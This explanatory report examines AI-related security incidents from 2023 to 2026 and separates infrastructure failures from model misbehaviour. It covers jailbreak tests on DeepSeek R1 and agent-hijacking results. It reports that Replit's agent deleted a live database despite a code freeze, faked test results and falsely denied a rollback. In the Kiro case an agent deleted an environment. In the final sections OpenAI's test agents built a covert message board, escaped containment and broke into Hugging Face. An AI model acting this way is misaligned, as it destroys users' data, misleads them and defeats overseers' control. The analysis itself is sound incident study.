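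The leak became part of the case again in January 2024, when the Garante formally charged OpenAI with several violations, including failing to notify it of the breach within 72 hours. That is a general GDPR duty, not specific to AI. The breach had potentially affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI said it had told the Irish regulator on 23 March, with a breakdown by country, because it was about to open an Irish subsidiary, and had assumed in good faith that the regulator would inform Italy. But OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the breach happened, so the Garante thought it should have notified Italy directly.

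The Garante announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

Press coverage of the original order was better than one might expect. The Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) put "unlawful data collection" in the headline, which matches the authority's main concern. The second paragraph reported that ChatGPT had suffered a leak on 20 March. That was also accurate, but a reader who stopped there would probably have connected the two and concluded that Italy had acted against ChatGPT for losing people's card details.

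### DeepSeek's open database

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a reportedly much lower cost. Within a week its app was the most popular download in the United States. The security firm Wiz then examined the company's defences and found an open database.

Wiz first listed about 30 DeepSeek subdomains that anyone could reach over the internet. Most looked harmless, but two had unusual network ports open that led to a ClickHouse database, which companies often use to store and analyse logs. Wiz's researchers could type commands into it from a web browser. They listed its tables and found one called log_stream, with more than a million entries dating back to 6 January. It held chat messages in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

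The database also gave outsiders full control over its contents. Wiz thought an attacker might have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, but did not try this itself, for ethical reasons.

DeepSeek closed the hole quickly. Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that it took "less than an hour" (Satter, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*). Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reported that DeepSeek closed it half an hour after Wiz's messages and never replied to them.

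Wiz therefore showed that a stranger could read DeepSeek users' messages, but not that anyone outside Wiz had done so, although Luttwak stressed how easy the database was to find. Wiz also did not show how many people were affected, because one person using a chatbot can generate many log entries. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025), an explainer from another security company, said the leaked data belonged to "over one million users". A few lines later it gave the correct figure of a million lines of logs.

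Wiz, which sells cloud security, concluded more broadly that the immediate security risks of AI applications come from "the infrastructure and tools supporting them" rather than from futuristic threats. That may well be right, but one open database is weak evidence for it. To show that infrastructure is the larger risk, Wiz would have had to compare it with harms from models, which it did not do.

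### Fifty harmful requests

Two days after Wiz published its findings, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 itself. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours that includes cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities. They used an automated program to search for a jailbreak that would get R1 to comply with each request. Refusals were detected by software and the results checked by people. The assessment cost less than $50.

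R1 complied with all 50 requests, an attack success rate of 100%. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%, the lowest rate in the test. SecurityWeek reported that the other models ranged from 36% to 96%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the 96% rate, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*.

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models. R1 did much worse than o1-preview, but only two requests worse than Llama, against which the attack succeeded on 48 of 50 (96%). Such a small gap could easily be chance. If the attack's true success rate against R1 across all of HarmBench were 95%, it would still succeed on every request in a random sample of 50 about one time in thirteen.

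The test is good evidence that R1 had almost no resistance to this attack. It can't show how often ordinary users received dangerous answers, because they don't run automated jailbreaking programs. It also can't explain the weakness. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but didn't test that. One reader pointed out under Cisco's post that DeepSeek might simply have put little effort into safety training.

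In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) examined R1 alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers can *fine-tune*, or train further for their own purposes, and concluded that the safeguards of all of them were "easily removed". Cisco's own researchers have since become more cautious about success rates from single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) warned that such a rate may not be enough to base safety and security decisions on. When they added attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the ranking of the models changed.

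Fixing either of DeepSeek's faults would not have fixed the other. An open database harms the people who typed the messages, while a jailbreak mostly endangers third parties, whom the user might defraud or poison. Another reader commenting on Cisco's post thought that calling R1 a security risk "sounds like a joke", because people could run it on their own hardware. For those users, the reader was mostly right about the jailbreak, but a business that puts the model in front of customers can be embarrassed by its output, as DPD was when its chatbot swore.

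### The headlines that week

Coverage of the database was mostly precise. Satter's Reuters headline on "sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web" described the event correctly and attributed it to Wiz. SecurityWeek's *Unprotected DeepSeek Database Exposed Chats, Other Sensitive Information* was better because it identified what failed. TechRadar's *DeepSeek security breach* slightly overstated the evidence, since its headline also described a million records as "reportedly leaked".

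Journalists had more trouble with the jailbreak test, in which Cisco checked whether R1 would help somebody who asked for something harmful. They often described it in words that would have suited the database. Fortune (2025) wrote of "big holes in its security safeguards". FM magazine's *DeepSeek use comes with significant security risks, research finds* told its readers, who work in finance, that the model lacked guardrails "to protect against cyber risks". A finance director might reasonably take this to mean that hackers could get into the company's accounts through DeepSeek. The mislabelling was mild, and Cisco had encouraged it by calling its work a "security assessment" that revealed "critical safety flaws".

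Gizmodo gave DeepSeek an F in safety in its headline, but called R1 the "least secure" mainstream model to take the test so far in the article. Its example of a secure chatbot was one that would refuse to write a script designed to make a particular person believe a conspiracy theory. Most people would be more likely to call such a chatbot responsible, or perhaps overcautious, than secure.

Reports more often bundled model misbehaviour with ordinary insecurity than made outright errors. *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune article, shows how this can happen without a single false sentence. The article first appeared on the morning of 29 January and covered two findings, both about the model. An audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of information sources, had found that DeepSeek's chatbot gave wrong answers or none to 83% of questions about the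 news. The security firm Kela had jailbroken R1 into giving instructions for bombs and toxins.

The next day, Fortune updated the article with the Wiz discovery. The new paragraphs described the open database accurately, and a note at the end disclosed the update. But the headline still mentioned only misinformation and bomb instructions, and the paragraph after the Wiz material began "These revelations will no doubt bolster the Western backlash". The article then moved on to OpenAI's complaint that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, the US Navy's warning and an Italian privacy inquiry. A reader would come away with one long list of DeepSeek's problems that didn't distinguish between a model that wrote bomb instructions and a database without a password.

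TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* combined the two problems more directly. It reported on a study of harmful output, conducted by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products, and then said this "security warning" added to concerns about the previous week's data breach. The study provided no new information about the breach.

Articles that combine these problems can help someone deciding whether to install DeepSeek's app, who wants to know about all of them and may not care which engineers would have to fix each one. But they can mislead readers who use them to answer a narrower question, such as whether R1 is safe to run on a computer that never contacts DeepSeek.

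The OECD's incident monitor combined even more subjects. Its entry *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) classes the open database as an AI incident, on the grounds that the system's "use and data management" led directly to harm. The monitor's software also filed stories about government bans, a dispute over DeepSeek's American trademark and the fall in technology shares under that entry. Its labels for individual stories are also inconsistent. It classed the Italian regulator's request for information about personal data as a hazard, meaning that harm was only plausible, but a similar request from South Korea's regulator as an incident.

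### Why governments restricted DeepSeek

Governments acted within days, and several gave only brief reasons. Krebs on Security (2025) quoted the notice sent to US House of Representatives staff, and Meyer quoted the Navy. The reported reasons for the Pentagon, NASA, Taiwan, Italy and South Korea come from news stories in the OECD's entry. The fullest explanation is the Tennessee Department of Finance and Administration's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025).

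| Authority | Action | Reported reason | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | Restricted DeepSeek on its devices | Attackers were using DeepSeek to spread malicious software | Security |
| US Navy | Told members not to use it | "Security and ethical concerns" over the model's origin and use | Unspecified |
| Pentagon | Blocked it on some networks | Employees had connected to Chinese servers | Data transfer |
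| NASA | Banned employees from using it | Security and privacy | Security and data |
| Taiwan | Banned it in public agencies | Data might leak or cross the border | Security and data transfer |
| Italy's data protection authority | Opened an inquiry | Handling of personal data | Data protection law |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | Demanded an explanation | Handling of personal data | Data protection law |
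| Tennessee | Blocked it, then advised keeping the block | Cybersecurity, harmful content, chemical and biological risks | Security and model conduct |

Tennessee's timeline also lists Australia and the states of Texas, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia and Iowa among those that banned DeepSeek from government devices, but it doesn't give their reasons.

Most of these concerns don't depend on either of that week's findings. If Chinese law can require DeepSeek to hand over users' data, a government may object to its staff sending data to China even if the database has a strong password and the model refuses every harmful request. The dates also support this. Italy's regulator asked its questions on 28 January, the day before Wiz published, and the House warning was in the press by 30 January, the day before Cisco's test appeared. The House warning concerned malicious software, but it is unclear from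 the quoted part of the notice whether attackers were hiding that software in fake DeepSeek apps or asking the model to write it.

Journalists sometimes blurred the reasons for bans. Krebs on Security, summarising a TechCrunch report, wrote that Italy and Taiwan had moved to ban DeepSeek "over security concerns". That description is reasonable for Taiwan, but the Italian authority was asking about the handling of personal data, which a company may have no right to hold even if it keeps the data secure.

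In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) took a different approach. Its language was fierce, but it made four separate, numbered findings, on the flow of Americans' data to China, censorship of the model's answers, the alleged copying of American models, and DeepSeek's use of restricted chips. None of the four covered the open database or the jailbreak test.

Tennessee is the only authority here that clearly relied on the jailbreak test. The state blocked DeepSeek on 30 January, before Cisco published the test, but the March assessment that recommended keeping the ban included the results. That assessment was supposed to cover vulnerabilities that might affect the use of DeepSeek on the state's networks and equipment. It listed R1's failure to block any of Cisco's prompts as the first "core security vulnerability", followed by the weak encryption in DeepSeek's Android app. It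 listed the open database later, under data privacy.

Calling jailbreaks security failures is defensible, since many security professionals do. But a model that will explain how to write ransomware doesn't make the user's office network easier to break into. For a civil servant using DeepSeek's app, the encryption and the storage of data in China were much more relevant.

The assessment also got the comparison wrong. It gave jailbreak success rates of 14% for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and 36% for Google's Gemini. The GPT-4o figure cannot be right, because the lowest rate in Cisco's test was 26%, for o1-preview. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that Tennessee lists as its first reference, stated that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts and Gemini 64%. Somebody probably read the results backwards, as those seem to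 be the shares that got through. CX Today, describing Cisco's chart, reported that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o, which fits a jailbreak success rate of 86% for GPT-4o, not 14%.

So the state's comparison of DeepSeek with its American rivals made GPT-4o look about six times as resistant as it probably was. The mistake may not have changed the decision, because Tennessee had several other reasons to keep the app off its devices. It matters more for the state's recommendation to ban DeepSeek's "variants" too. R1 is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A copy on a server in Nashville would send nothing to China, and DeepSeek's open database would be irrelevant to it. The case against that copy has to rest on how the model behaves, and the assessment's comparison of the models' behaviour was wrong.

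### Testing the model without the company

In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST published tests that kept most of these questions separate. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised work by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported separate results for ability, cost, jailbreaking, censorship and *agent hijacking*, which it defines as indirect prompt injection against an agent.

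DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is far wider than the one between R1 and GPT-4o in Cisco's test, but the two tests used different attacks and mostly different models, so their figures don't show whether anyone's safeguards had improved.

The hijacking result was new, and more relevant to an organisation that wants to use the model. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. This shows that a fault in the model can endanger the person using it, which the HarmBench requests could not show. However,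 NIST's summary gives only the ratio, and a risk 12 times as high might still be tolerable if the American models' risk was very small, but not if it was moderate.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is a concern about what a model writes, and neither an open database nor a jailbreak is evidence of it. An agency could care about one of these three problems and not the others.

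TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that CAISI ran the models on its own computers rather than through DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore apply to any downloaded copy, but provide no evidence on whether DeepSeek had secured its databases or where it sent users' data. The headline obscured this distinction, because "easier to hack" could describe either the models or DeepSeek's systems. The announcement was also openly political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion much broader than the tests could support.

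By 2026, official reporting on DeepSeek was less complete. CAISI's May evaluation of the company's newer V4 Pro model (CAISI, 2026) covered capability and cost but included no findings on jailbreaking or hijacking. The research organisation FAR.AI did test its safeguards, and *Security Stress Test* reports that they failed almost completely under attack. Even a good result would have reassured only some users. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI noted that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreak prompts.

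## Mid-2025 to mid-2026: AI agents with access to real systems

CAISI measured how often attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents in a simulated environment, where stolen passwords caused no real harm. By the time it published the results in September 2025, companies had given agents access to real databases, and an agent had deleted one of them. An agent's mistake can damage systems directly, but only those it has permission to change.

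Suppose a coding agent carries out 1,000 tasks a month and, on one of them, tries to delete a database it should have kept. Even if its developer retrained it to make this mistake ten times rarer, it would still happen about once a year. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. An engineer loses an afternoon rebuilding the database if the agent can reach only a test copy, but customers may lose their records if it can reach the live one.

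The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of leading AI developers, describes a model's errors as probabilistic and hard to predict. Access is better suited to conventional controls, which behave the same way every time, so the group favours giving an agent only the access its task requires, a rule called *least privilege*. However, an agent without access to live systems cannot repair them. When a company grants broad access anyway, a careless permission and a model's mistake can combine in one incident, which is how mixed failures became common.

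### McDonald's hiring chatbot

The McDonald's hiring chatbot had no such power in 2025, and the permissions that failed belonged to a human login. About 90% of the chain's franchisees recruited through McHire, a website where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, became curious about McHire after reading Reddit complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers.

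ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* is their account of what they did. They applied for a job and tried a prompt injection on Olivia, which got them nowhere because the bot seemed to be limited to preset responses. Then they noticed a small login link for Paradox staff on the page where restaurant owners sign in. They typed 123456 as both username and password, and found themselves administrators of a test restaurant.

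That account should have shown them only the test restaurant's applicants. But McHire fetched each applicant's record by number, and their own test application was about number 64,185,742. When they lowered the number by one, they got a stranger's name and contact details. The server had not checked whether their account was allowed to see that record, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (the "IDOR" in their title). The records also contained tokens that would have let them log in as the applicants.

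Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, a figure they apparently took from the record number. Paradox disputed this in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), saying that the records were chat interactions, not job applications, and that most contained no personal information about applicants. If so, fewer than about 32 million records did, and the number of applicants was probably smaller still, because some people had probably applied more than once.

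The researchers found personal information in five of the seven records they opened, which is very weak evidence against Paradox. If only half of all the records contained such information, a random sample of seven would still include at least five that did 23% of the time, and these seven were not a random sample. The safest reading is that about 64 million records were exposed, belonging to a smaller but unknown number of people.

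Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* named the bot in its headline and mentioned the password only in the line below. Bernard (2025), in *Fast Food, Weak Passwords*, put the password first, but then wrote of "a gaping security hole in Olivia". Olivia, the bot, was the part of McHire that the researchers had tried and failed to trick.

The software-generated explanation in the OECD's *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025) classes the exposure as an AI incident because the chatbot had collected the data. By that reasoning, an ordinary web form would be to blame for any leak of what people typed into it.

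Paradox took responsibility. It disabled the login within two hours of the researchers' report, corrected the access check, and confirmed both repairs the next day. It said that only the researchers had used the test account since 2019 and its own security tests had missed the access fault.

By the but-for test, this was an infrastructure failure, because a flawless chatbot would have put the same details into the same database. The two faults were the weak password on the test account and the lack of a working access check. Fixing either would have stopped Carroll and Curry, but the access check was the more serious problem. Without it, a restaurant manager with a genuine login could have read other restaurants' applicants' details, while the weak password alone would have exposed only a test restaurant.

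Krebs on Security (2025) soon reported another security failure at Paradox, in which malware on the device of a developer in Vietnam had stolen hundreds of mostly weak passwords. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox said that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

### Replit and the code freeze

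On 18 July 2025, nine days after Paradox's statement, Jason Lemkin announced that an AI agent had deleted his company's live database. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was spending 12 days building an application on Replit, where an agent writes the software a user describes. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* he had told the agent so repeatedly.

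The agent also reportedly invented test results and thousands of users. It falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his post reporting that the rollback had worked.

"Rogue" was Lemkin's own word, and journalists adopted it quickly. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* used it in the headline, as did the Economic Times. The Stack instead presented the story as one of a "vibe coding" chief executive deleting a production database. (*Vibe coding* means building software by describing it to an AI tool rather than writing it.)

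Misalignment is a real possibility here, because nobody had asked for the deletion and Lemkin had forbidden changes. But the agent may have lost track of the freeze or misjudged what its command would do. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent's reply was that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's account of itself is weak evidence. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem.

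Masad acknowledged both the agent's action and the access that allowed it. He wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". Software companies normally keep the production system that customers use separate from a development copy, where they can break things. Replit began separating the two automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that it was also improving its rollback system and building a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Until then, Lemkin's freeze was only a request to the model, and nothing enforced it.

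The deletion resulted from both model misbehaviour and ordinary computer insecurity. The agent ignored the freeze, and Replit had not yet separated the development and production databases. Either obeying the freeze or separating the databases would have saved the production data.

The agent's false claim about the rollback should be judged separately. The backups worked, so the delay the claim caused was purely a model failure, and separating the databases would not make the agent's statements more reliable. The claim also seems to have persisted after it was corrected. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for classifying the event, although Lemkin recovered the data.

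### Moltbook's plotting agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and begun inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence escapes human control.

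Meanwhile, anyone could have taken over any agent on Moltbook. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* first reported the flaw, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security firm found it independently. Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service. Websites that use Supabase often send a key to every visitor's browser. This is safe if the owner has switched on row-level security, which limits the rows of the database each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not switched it on, so the key gave Wiz's researchers the powers of an administrator.

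Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records. They included 1.5 million tokens, each of which let its holder post as a particular agent, and 4,060 private conversations. Agents had shared passwords for other services in some of those conversations. Wiz also reported 35,000 exposed email addresses, but its more detailed figures don't obviously add up to that: it mentions more than 17,000 owners of agents and another 29,631 addresses from a sign-up list. Either many owners had no address on file or the figure of 35,000 is too low.

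Moltbook's maintainers needed several attempts to fix the flaw, and finished on the night of 31 January, about three hours after Wiz first contacted them. After the first repair, strangers could no longer read the most sensitive tables but could still rewrite any post on the site, which Wiz demonstrated by changing one.

The database also undermined Moltbook's claim to have 1.5 million agents, because it showed that only about 17,000 people owned them, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. People could impersonate an agent without using the security hole, because the site never checked whether a post came from a model or a person running a short script.

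Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out who had really been posting. Most agents on the site used software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps write something. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while one that a person kept prompting would not. He measured this with the coefficient of variation,

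*CoV* = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4.2 and 3.8 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.05, while one that posts at intervals of 12 minutes, 9 hours and 18 minutes has a CoV above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as signs of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced, with the rest in between. He also traced six viral phenomena, such as the religion and the manifestos, to the first agents that posted about them, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous.

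Timing is an indirect measure, because a server fault can also make an agent post irregularly. Li's best check used a 44-hour shutdown after the breach, which forced every owner to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits his theory that people were watching those agents closely. But promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts did not correlate with timing. His percentages are therefore rough, though the result for the viral posts is harder to dismiss. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, had separately found that several famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

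Even an agent that posted without prompting was following a character someone had written for it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A model told to play a machine that despises humanity may write a manifesto because its owner wanted it to. To show that agents were plotting, someone would need to see their instructions as well as their posts.

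The exposed data and the alarming posts should therefore be judged separately. The exposure was an infrastructure failure, since better-behaved agents would not have protected anyone's email address. However, Moltbook's founder said AI had written all the site's code. If a coding model wrongly left out row-level security, that model failed too, but the founder's remark doesn't establish what he asked for or whether the tool warned him. The cause of most of the posts is undetermined. Neither Wiz nor Li showed that an intruder had used the security hole to write any of them.

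Press coverage of Moltbook's open database was generally accurate. Fortune (2026) reported Wiz's findings alongside the talk of a singularity, and pointed out that the findings could undermine that talk. Unlike DeepSeek's open database, which had revealed nothing about how its model behaved, Moltbook's was a good reason to cover security and model behaviour together, because it gave readers grounds to doubt that they were looking at model behaviour at all.

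The hole could also have led to a mixed failure, in which an intruder edited a popular post to include a prompt injection and other people's agents obeyed it. Wiz warned of this danger but did not report that it had happened.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's AI tools had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that in mid-December engineers had let an agent called Kiro change a system that customers used. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted the report's detail that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

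The system was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's two mainland China regions. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the sources told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) that someone had made too broad. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. No customers had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to production systems.

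Headlines disagreed about whether an AI tool had caused an AWS outage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) collects several that blamed the tool, including Engadget's "13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools". CRN ran the opposite headline, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, which used "confirms" to describe the company's own denial.

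Amazon is right that the permissions were dangerous no matter who held them. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment and caused an equally long outage. But the but-for test depends on whether the outage would have happened without Kiro, and this shows only that it could have. If the Financial Times is right, the engineers gave Kiro a problem and the agent chose deletion as the solution. If it had chosen a less destructive fix, Cost Explorer would have kept running even though the role was still misconfigured.

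The comparison with "any developer tool" is particularly weak. A conventional tool deletes an environment because somebody wrote or ran a command to delete it, whereas an agent may delete one without the user knowing beforehand. Broad permissions are riskier when nobody reviews the agent's actions before it takes them.

Kiro's choice to delete the environment doesn't by itself show that it misbehaved. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal procedure in cloud engineering, and often a sensible one on a test system. If the engineers had in effect asked for a rebuild, Kiro did roughly what they asked and the fault was theirs. Anyone with the logs could check this, but the public has only anonymous employees' accounts and a statement from Amazon, which sells Kiro. The statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

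On this evidence, the outage is best classified as a mixed failure, because either narrower permissions or a better decision by the agent would have prevented it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports another claim by Amazon, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. This could justify treating Kiro like any other tool if Amazon compared agents and engineers doing similar work with similar access, but the reported statement included no figures.

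Amazon's new review rule can catch a bad decision by an agent or an engineer, so the company didn't need to settle which was at fault before adopting it. But how well the rule works depends on the reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may approve requests without reading them, which creates only an illusion of oversight.

The number of outages is also disputed. The Financial Times reported at least two involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, Amazon said the second incident had not touched a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if something went wrong internally. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) repeats "at least two outages" without mentioning the denial. It also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the reported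 problem was that engineers had allowed them.

### The source code of Claude Code

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the full source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in the public package for a routine update. The leak made news, but the agent had not caused it. Shazhaev (2026), in *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*, reports that developers copied some 512,000 lines of the code within hours. Five days before the update, a misconfigured content management system had left nearly 3,000 of the company's internal files open to the public.

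The leaked code was the software around the model that manages its memory, connects it to tools and organises its work. Competitors could learn from it, but they did not get the model. The leak exposed no customer information either, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic used a copyright request to have copies removed from GitHub, where programmers share code. The request affected more than 8,000 repositories instead of the intended 96, and the company later corrected it.

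Anthropic attributed the leak to a packaging error, and nothing in these accounts contradicts that. It was an infrastructure failure that checking the package's contents before release would have prevented, regardless of how good the model was. By contrast, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models themselves entered three organisations' systems during tests that summer.

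The OECD's monitor covers the source code leak in at least three entries, each time alongside another story. *Anthropic Faces Security Scrutiny After Claude Code and Mythos AI Leaks* (2026) combines it with the disclosure of an unreleased model. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) includes it with Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies had copied Claude's abilities. *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) adds the company's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. That decision was about what the model could do and was unrelated to the packaging error.

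The entry on the two leaks also contradicts itself. According to its summary, no direct harm had occurred, but according to the explanation below, harm had "materialized" because publishing the code violated Anthropic's intellectual property. The monitor classed the event as an AI incident on that basis. A company would suffer the same kind of loss if it accidentally published the source code of a spreadsheet program.

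The labels in the table below are typical of the coverage, though some reports of each event were more careful.

| Event | Type of failure | Label the press used |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's hiring site, July 2025 | Infrastructure: a default password and a faulty access check | AI hiring bot exposes applicants |
| Replit, July 2025 | Mixed: the agent ignored a freeze and could reach the live database | AI goes rogue |
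| Moltbook, January 2026 | Infrastructure for the exposed data; undetermined for the alarming posts | Exposed database; early signs of the singularity |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Mixed, on the Financial Times's account: a destructive choice and a misconfigured role | AI-caused outage, or "not AI" |
| Claude Code's source, March 2026 | Infrastructure: a packaging error | AI leak |

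## July to October 2026: AI models reach real companies' systems during tests

At Replit and Amazon, somebody had given the agent access to the system it damaged. Between 21 July and 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked companies or people who had given them no access.

The models were all taking cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can break into computers. Many of these tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of text (the flag) on a target machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute had switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using the models for hacking, in order to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had been told to attack a target, and with the filters off, little besides its containment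 and its own judgement stopped it from attacking other systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced the behaviour to May. Agents in training could install software from an internal package store, which OpenAI provided so they would not have to contact public sites directly.

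On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file it needed. Agents that were supposed to work alone soon found such notes and added their own.

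| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Began using the package store as a message board | Did not yet notice |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the store | One team observed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator's control of the store during a hacking test | Traced an alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
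| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, closed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet, rebuilt the message board and shared Hugging Face users' exposed credentials | Did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect this |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face, which had just announced an intrusion, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
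| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Traced an alert to the agents, told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident |

OpenAI missed its clearest warning on 27 June, when responders had already worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. When the store failed a week later, the leaders of the response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. They dealt with the damage to the store, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

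At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

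On 17 July OpenAI still thought it might be one of the victims. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems.

### What OpenAI thought had failed

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI attributed the incident to both misaligned models and missing safeguards.

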